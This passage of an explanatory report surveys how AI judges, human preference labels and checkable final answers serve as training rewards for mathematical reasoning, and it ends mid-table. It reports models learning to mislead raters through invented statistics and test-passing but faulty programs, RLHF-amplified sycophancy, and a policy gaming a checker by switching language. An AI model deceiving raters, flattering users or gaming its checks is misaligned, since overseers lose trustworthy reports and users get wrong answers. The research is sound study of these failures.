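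But recognising a fact takes little reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines long arguments, using 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier error.

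Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as judges. Their main score combines the share of correct steps that a judge accepts with the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything gets zero. GPT-5 scored 85.8 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1, and Llama 3.3 70B 18.4. Llama's results imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and about 90% of wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 88% of correct steps and 21% of wrong ones.

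The other weak judges also failed by marking nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and an open model accepted the step without mentioning the problem. A leading process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, scored 78.3 on an older test of finding the first error but only 37.3 on the new one. The older test was easier, and most of its questions had a single final answer. These results are for 2025 models, and the best current ones would probably do better.

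Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. Each of the three models that had written the solutions judged its own steps, and on most problems it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right. They take this as grounds for optimism. But beating that share is a low bar, because a judge could match it by marking every step correct. If a model got only 20% of its steps right, a judge that rejected every step would score 80%.

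Their experiment with extra computation is more informative. Letting one open model, gpt-oss-20b, reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the same model made no meaningful difference. We would expect this if the quick checks mostly repeat the same errors.

### Difficulty and the judge's own ability

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's ability to solve problems affects its ability to check answers. In the study, 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's answers to more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges didn't see the reference answers. An answer counted as right if its final result was right, even if the reasoning was unsound.

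On easy problems, better solvers were hardly better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, judging improved at a threshold of solving ability rather than steadily. In some cases, including the hardest problems, GPT-4o helped no more as a judge than a model with seven billion parameters, and neither helped much.

Harder problems also made judges reject more right answers. This makes sense if a judge works out its own solution, gets it wrong and then rejects the answer that disagrees with it. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught, but they caught fewer when a stronger model had written the answers, because its mistakes were harder to notice.

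Zhou and colleagues tested models that are now old, but their results suggest that learning to judge deep reasoning will be hard. On harder problems, fewer answers are right, and the judge recognises a smaller share of the right ones. If a strong model wrote the answers, the judge also accepts more of the wrong ones. Suppose the judge in the earlier table accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When one answer in a hundred is right, only about 3% of the answers it accepts are right, down from 16%.

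### Grading proofs with planted mistakes

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). People planted mistakes in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

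The study measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with large disagreements counting more heavily. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53. A majority vote over 16 attempts helped only a little, partly because the settings made the attempts very similar.

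The researchers also built TROJAN, a system that produces flawed proofs automatically. A language model receives a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target grade. It adds mistakes that should lower the score to that grade, then criticises and revises its work until they do. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, their agreement with the intended grades was 0.78.

Planting mistakes in proofs could supply the bad answers that contrastive training needs, since whoever plants a mistake knows where it is. Training on such proofs raised one model's agreement with the intended grades from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the correct solution and marking scheme. Without them, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance.

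Ospanov and colleagues improved some judges by having them argue for each possible grade before choosing one. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from about 0.46 to 0.63. But this method also needs a correct solution, so it can't be used for a new theorem.

### Checking research mathematics

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could submit solutions, and the Harvard Department of Mathematics reports that some were nearly impossible to vet. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the project recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions to ten problems without knowing which system had written them. At least two specialists read each solution.

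For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The referees often found that the solutions gave routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key step only by "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A judge that rewards detail could easily score such a proof too highly. Mohammed Abouzaid said one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to The FAS Current, a Harvard publication.

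Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, looked more closely at such gaps. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, write eight proofs for three of the first-round problems. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important unjustified claim. In one, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result" and reasoned correctly from there, although the point of the problem was to determine whether that kind of statement holds.

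Checking the citations would not have revealed this, because the model cited nothing for the claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a language model whether the claim needs a proof. All five claims it flagged were real gaps, but it found gaps in only four of the eight proofs. The other four used a real theorem or a standard technique where it doesn't apply. Eight proofs are a small sample, but this suggests why a judge needs to understand the mathematics rather than rely on the style of the argument.

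Systems from late 2026 are much better at producing proofs. In the third round of First Proof (2026), held in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems. ProofCouncil, software from an academic team that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine, but it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil may have gained from better checking, more attempts or both. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those ProofCouncil used, and their mistakes may overlap less than those of a single model.

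The third round also penalised wrong answers, so a system had a reason to submit nothing when it couldn't find a good proof. Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, had major errors in every solution it submitted.

Thirty experts met for two days to grade the third round, which had at most 50 solutions. Reinforcement learning can require scores for millions of answers, so most of those scores have to come from a method that takes less expert time.

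## Can human preferences teach a model to recognise correct reasoning?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and choose the one they prefer. They don't have to score the answers or explain what is good about them. The reward model learns from these choices, so whether it learns to recognise correct reasoning depends largely on whether the raters recognised it when they chose.

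### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The loss for one comparison is

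loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and if the rater chooses B, it is 1.31. Training looks for the scores with the lowest total loss. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefers A, the best gap is log(p / (1 − p)):

| Share of raters who prefer A | Fitted gap, r_A − r_B |
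|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

The formula contains no term for correctness. Suppose A is a proof with a false step on page 11 and B is a correct proof. If the raters can't find the false step and split evenly, the model learns to give both proofs the same score. If A is more persuasive and the raters prefer it 60% of the time, the model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B.

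Raters can also split evenly when they strongly disagree. When comparing two treatment plans, half the raters might care most about preventing a stroke and the other half about preventing another bleed. The fitted gap between the plans is then zero, although each rater thinks one of them is clearly better.

Hiring more raters doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the flawed proof, a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

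Even a small gap can matter a lot once a policy trains on the scores. In the target distribution from the first section, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the flawed proof by 1.5 when λ = 1, but by about 58 when λ = 0.1. In the second case, a policy that used to write the two proofs equally often would write the flawed one 98% of the time.

### From backflips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

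A formula that rewards a good backflip is hard to write, but anyone can see whether a robot has done one. The method works well for such tasks because judging them is much easier than doing them. Christiano and colleagues still allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of choices were random. This caps the predicted preference at 95%, so one mistake on an obvious pair has a limited effect on the scores.

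OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking saves time, because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the language model. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

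The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new raters with 69.6%. So the reward models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would.

High agreement is a good result if the goal is to imitate raters. But it doesn't measure correctness, because raters who are all persuaded by the same wrong argument agree perfectly.

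### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to win raters' approval without giving better answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

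The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct decisions. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had already answered the reading questions without a time limit, and each program had a full set of tests.

For the reading task, they trained one policy with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and another with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task. For programs, there was too little human data to train a reward model, so the policy received a reward for passing the two simplest tests. The raters worked similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

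| Before and after training | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Share of raters' decisions that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

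The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the rater's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

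Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and raters mistook their wrong answers for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments about a passage they never received, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut the policy's copy of the passage so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It cut off about a third of the programming problems too.

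Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but other changes also affected the original result.

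The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend withholding the passage as realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text, and add that common training software often cuts texts short. But their paper didn't mention either limitation and presented the setup as standard practice.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often raters would accept wrong answers from the repaired model. They also agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

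The two experiments are largely consistent. A reward model that doesn't see the passage can't learn which answers are true, and a rater who has no time to read it is in a similar position. When given the passage, a reward model based on ordinary users' votes helped a policy answer correctly much more often. But a fairly short text contained everything needed to settle those questions, which isn't the case when judging a treatment plan.

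### What sways raters

When raters can't check an answer, they may judge it by superficial features, of which length is the best known. Researchers measure the influence of length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimating how much it contributes to the score gap. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, where users compare chatbots that search the web. The platforms differ in their questions as well as their raters, so the raters' expertise may not fully explain the lower coefficient on SciArena.

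Citations can also win votes without supporting the claims they accompany. In *Search Arena* (2025), citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, so users rewarded both almost equally. The researchers on SciArena, by contrast, preferred citations that matched the claims.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, controlling for length and content. Researchers were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more citations, but slightly more likely to choose one with a wider range of sources. The effect of length was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could open the cited sources and knew the subject well enough to use them.

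Reward models can exaggerate such tastes or pick up new ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of two answers used lists or similar formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could therefore use both features as weak clues to what raters like.

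The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People liked added structure about as much as the reward models did. But when the rewrite added jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Extra training on examples where the rewritten answer was worse only reduced the average disagreement across all the features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

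Wen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers sounded assertive. In their own reading task, raters became more likely to be completely sure that a wrong argument was right.

For difficult reasoning, the most worrying bias may be toward agreeing with the user, known as sycophancy. A user who asks a model to confirm a false theorem may prefer a neat proof of it to a correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this bias gets into the reward. For a question that contains a false belief, they take every pair of one answer that agrees and one that corrects the user, and average

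log(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If the average log-odds of agreeing answers winning are positive and the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, the reward model scores agreement higher on average. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They win 54% of the time overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.1, because the large negative value from the tenth pair outweighs the small positive values from the other nine. Raters who firmly reject the worst flattery can therefore greatly reduce the reward model's preference for agreement.

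Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling produced more sycophancy on those questions and less on the others.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. This would work well if developers knew which beliefs were false, but for a hard mathematical claim, that is what the judge is supposed to find out.

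These biases can affect widely used products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Chandna and colleagues blame such cases on feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid raters. Paid raters have less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else, but a rater who shares the user's mistake may still reward an answer that agrees with it.

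### Random mistakes are easier to survive

Some raters simply choose carelessly. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, a true preference of p appears in the data as

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 90% and e = 30%, the observed preference is 66%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7, but the better answer still scores higher. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, enough data will recover the right order. A bias that makes the worse answer win 60% of the time reverses the order, and more data only reinforces the error.

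Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar pattern in real reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But flipping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than flipping those of the most clear-cut 30%. Tired or hurried raters are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

Accuracy on pairs can also fail to reveal the damage done by flipped labels. As Wu flipped more labels, using the reward model to choose among up to 64 answers helped less and less. With half the labels flipped, it was no better than choosing at random. But the chosen answer's score still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only that score would have thought the answers were improving.

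Wu also asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many had only a weak grasp of why they had chosen an answer, so their written explanations are poor evidence that they checked it. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong or random.

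### What preferences add

Correctness is only part of what people want from an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story, whose creativity, pace and plot a program can't easily verify. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for writing or ideas, and for such requests a rater's preference is close to what the developer wants to measure.

Preferences also matter when there is a right answer. A formal check would pass two correct proofs, but one may explain the main idea more clearly, and one may prove a more general result than the reader needs. The patient's own preferences are part of the standard for judging the treatment plan.

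Raters can also teach a model to be accurate when they have the evidence in front of them. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement may have come from example answers written by contractors, which the model was also trained on. But a rater can check a short summary against its source in a few minutes, so summarising is a good task for human feedback.

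Better raters and stricter procedures also help. Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons for HelpSteer3-Preference, using raters with relevant degrees for science questions and working programmers for code. Three to five people judged each pair, and they could search the web. On RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle errors and misleading style, reward models trained on these comparisons scored 82.4%, about ten points above the previous best.

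Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The remaining judgements had an agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it may also remove some of the hard cases that a judge of deep reasoning most needs to learn from.

### The price of careful judgement

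For ordinary chat answers, moderately careful raters are affordable. *HREF* (2024) paid $16 an hour to people with degrees who had passed a screening test, and they agreed 67% of the time. Expert work takes much longer to compare. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on tasks from many occupations, professionals spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time.

InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. One comparison per prompt would take 37 hours at four seconds each. At an hour each, the comparisons would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work and cost over $500,000, even at $16 an hour. Labeling Hard2Verify took 500 hours, which suggests that long proofs can take more than an hour each.

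Expertise and references don't guarantee agreement either. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders had the case and a reference solution when they scored answers to open-ended business cases. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Each grader had first written their own list of criteria, so some of the disagreement was about what a good answer should contain.

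People agree much more when the questions are narrow. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, human raters judged whether each piece of work met specific criteria, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. Someone still has to choose the right criteria, but it is much better to ask an expert whether a theorem applies than which proof they prefer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that most reward models generalise poorly, and their performance can drop sharply when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning changes. This is discouraging for the cheapest plan, which would be to collect careful labels on problems that experts can check quickly and hope that the reward model applies what it learns to harder ones.

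A model trained on preference labels learns mainly what raters can notice in the time they have. Raters can sometimes tell whether a short calculation is right, or whether a summary is accurate when the source is attached. But a rater with three minutes to judge a 20-page proof can tell little more than whether it looks like a competent mathematician wrote it, and a policy can learn to write proofs that look this way without learning to reason correctly.

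## Can checkable final answers supply the training signal?

A program that compares final answers with a key needs no rater, and its scores don't depend on how persuasive a solution sounds. It can also score millions of attempts at little cost. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), such a program replaces the reward model. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, notes that learning from whether an answer was correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. The harder part was doing this without damaging a language model's other abilities.

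### One round of RLVR

The AIME, an American mathematics competition, suits this method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose the answer to one problem is 809. A round of training then has five steps:

1. The policy writes several solutions, say eight, and puts each final answer in a marked place.
2. A program extracts the eight final answers.
3. The program compares each one with 809. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests instead.
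4. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Some developers give partial credit to code that passes only some of the tests.
5. Training updates the policy to favour the solutions that scored better.

A common method for the last step is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It takes each solution's reward r_i, subtracts the group's average, as in the earlier example of eight answers, and then also divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's *advantage*:

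A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one solution out of eight is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct solution has an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one has about −0.38.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
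| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push upward, and a rare failure gets an equally strong push downward. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO estimates this from the group. GRPO applies a solution's advantage to every token, so a false step in a solution with the right answer gets the same push as the sound steps around it. It also *clips* the update, which means it stops pushing a token once the token's probability has changed by a set amount, often about 20%.

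A group of eight solutions gives no training signal if all are right or all are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This seriously limits training on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains no correct solution about 92% of the time.

The developers of Skywork-OR1, a Chinese open model, therefore removed problems that their starting model always or never solved. During training, they also dropped any group of answers whose advantages were all zero (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*). RLVR can make occasional successes more common, but it needs at least one success to reinforce before it can start.

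### From DeepSeek-R1 to late 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this the standard method with its model R1 in January 2025. It first trained a version called R1-Zero with GRPO alone, without example solutions. It then used R1-Zero's reasoning to start a longer process that alternated between reinforcement learning and training on written solutions. Earlier attempts, according to He and colleagues, had mostly relied on elaborate search or on models that grade each step. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a simple rule for checking answers was enough for a large improvement.

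DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider that choice sound. Rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, which wastes some of the training signal but doesn't reward bad work.

Other developers quickly followed. Willison (2025) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that RLVR had become the major new stage of training that year. Karpathy observed that models trained this way learn on their own to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back when something fails.

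The scale of reinforcement learning has since grown. R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares this with two models from late 2026. The figure was more than 170% for Reflection's Beam and roughly 400% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, though the latter is partly an estimate. Beam's training included more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

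Lambert says reinforcement learning at the leading labs now covers about a million environments, many of which require a model to act over many steps instead of writing one answer. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will use 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute by the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Not all of that compute goes to tasks with a checkable result.

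### Two ways to write the same number

Checking a final answer sounds trivial, and for the AIME it nearly is. Other answers can take many forms. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give this pair:

1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²)

Two equal answers can be written differently, and a program that compares text character by character would reject one if the answer key contained the other. Better checkers convert both answers into a standard form or use algebra to test whether they are equal. Even these can fail because of a stray space, a unit or a different notation.

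Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which reference answers were rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms and given to four setups of widely used checkers. The strictest setup accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small relative error.

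In another of their studies, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers contain more words, the rules rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. A policy can learn to avoid such rejections. In one experiment, the policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

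One remedy is to have a small language model recheck the answers that the rule rejects. In one study, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. Using a language model for every check is riskier. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

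Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a finite set of tests can't cover every input. Suppose a program should report whether a number is prime, and the tests try 7, 8 and 11. A program that reports whether the number is odd passes all three but is wrong about 2 and 9. When researchers ran about 80 times as many tests on a popular set of programming problems, measured success rates fell, with the largest drops between 19% and 29%.

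Weak tests don't always harm training. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The damage depends on whether the policy can find and repeat a way to pass the tests with wrong answers.

### When the checker errs at random

Random errors are easier to analyse. As before, let a be the share of right answers that a checker accepts and b the share of wrong ones. If the errors depend on nothing else, a right answer earns a on average and a wrong one earns b. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever the two have in common, so the useful signal shrinks in proportion to

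a − b

The difference a − b is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model, the two MATH-500 checkers above. If the difference is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training on the reward pushes the policy toward wrong answers. If a random error flips each verdict with probability p, then a = 1 − p and b = p, so the difference is 1 − 2p.

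Plesner and colleagues tested how well this holds in practice. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem. Before calculating the reward, the researchers randomly flipped some of the test results, using four patterns. They then tested the trained model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results. The score is mostly the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for answers in the wrong format.

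| What each random error flips (10% error rate) | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| One test result for one program | 0.854 |
| All test results for one program | 0.864 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 |
| All test results for all 16 programs | 0.891 |

They studied the last pattern most closely. The average of two late measurements stayed within one point of the clean result at every error rate they tried up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. Each average comes from only three to six training runs. At 20%, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that 20% noise is harmless.

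At a 40% error rate, the best score fell to 0.817. At 50%, the test results carried no information, but the best score was 0.599, still above the untrained model's 0.487. This is probably because the noise did not affect the penalty for failing to put code in the required format, so the model could still learn the format.

The mathematics of whole-group errors is simple. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and an error replaces every r_i with 1 − r_i. The mean changes from m to 1 − m, so each solution's distance from the mean keeps its size and changes its sign:

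(1 − r_i) − (1 − m) = −(r_i − m)

The standard deviation doesn't change, so the whole list of advantages goes from A to −A. This happens with probability p, which gives an expected advantage of

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With p = 20%, the lone correct solution in a group of eight has an expected advantage of about +1.59 instead of +2.65, and each wrong one has −0.23 instead of −0.38. Training still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but more slowly. Clipping complicates this because it cuts off some of the larger changes.

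Errors in individual programs did more damage, perhaps partly because of groups in which all eight solutions are wrong. If an error flips every verdict in such a group, all eight solutions are marked correct, and the policy still learns nothing from the group. If errors affect solutions independently at a rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight wrong solutions passes. When exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65. On hard problems, most groups contain only wrong solutions, so much of what the policy learns could come from these errors.

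Wrong rewards hurt other models more. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which another Qwen model, trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with about 76% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed with 30% flipped. When researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew.

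Real judges also make errors that follow a pattern. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, and 0.704 with a judge of four billion. The scores the smaller judge gave kept rising while the programs were getting worse.

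Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of what the small judge accepted was wrong. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two judges differed in several ways, so it's hard to say exactly what went wrong. Still, the claim in the paper's title held for random errors and for the better judge, but not for the weaker one.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

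Even a checker that never misreads an answer can reward a bad argument. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example in which one of four coins, which should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, is counterfeit. The task is to find the fewest weighings on a balance that will identify it. The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. These wouldn't balance even if all four coins were genuine, so the conclusions it drew from the result were baseless. Its final answer of two weighings was still correct.

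Ye and colleagues express the problem with a short formula. Let α be the probability that the policy reasons soundly, and ε the probability that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

The second term is reward for unsound work, and it matters most on hard problems. Suppose ε is 5%. On an easy problem that the policy reasons through soundly 80% of the time, only about 1% of its right answers are unsound. On a hard problem that it reasons through soundly 2% of the time, about 71% of its right answers are unsound. Each of those unsound answers gets a large positive advantage, because right answers are rare in its group.

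Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found that reasoning models often reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded solutions by two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models gave the right final answer to 117 of 146 competition problems, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those 117 cases. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

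Olympiad problems often ask for every function or number with some property. The answer may be easy to guess from a few small cases, and most of the work is in proving that there are no other solutions. Checking only the final answer doesn't test that proof. Graders also penalise gaps that a user might forgive, so "unsound" here covers incomplete arguments as well as false ones.

Ye and colleagues found a lower rate in 2,000 samples from a smaller Qwen model. The reasoning was flawed in 26% of the responses with correct answers, as judged by Anthropic's model Claude rather than by people. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the problems, models and graders all differed.

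Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how such solutions go wrong. They trained a small Qwen model on final answers alone, and four people helped to sort its unsound solutions into six types:

| Type | What the model does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
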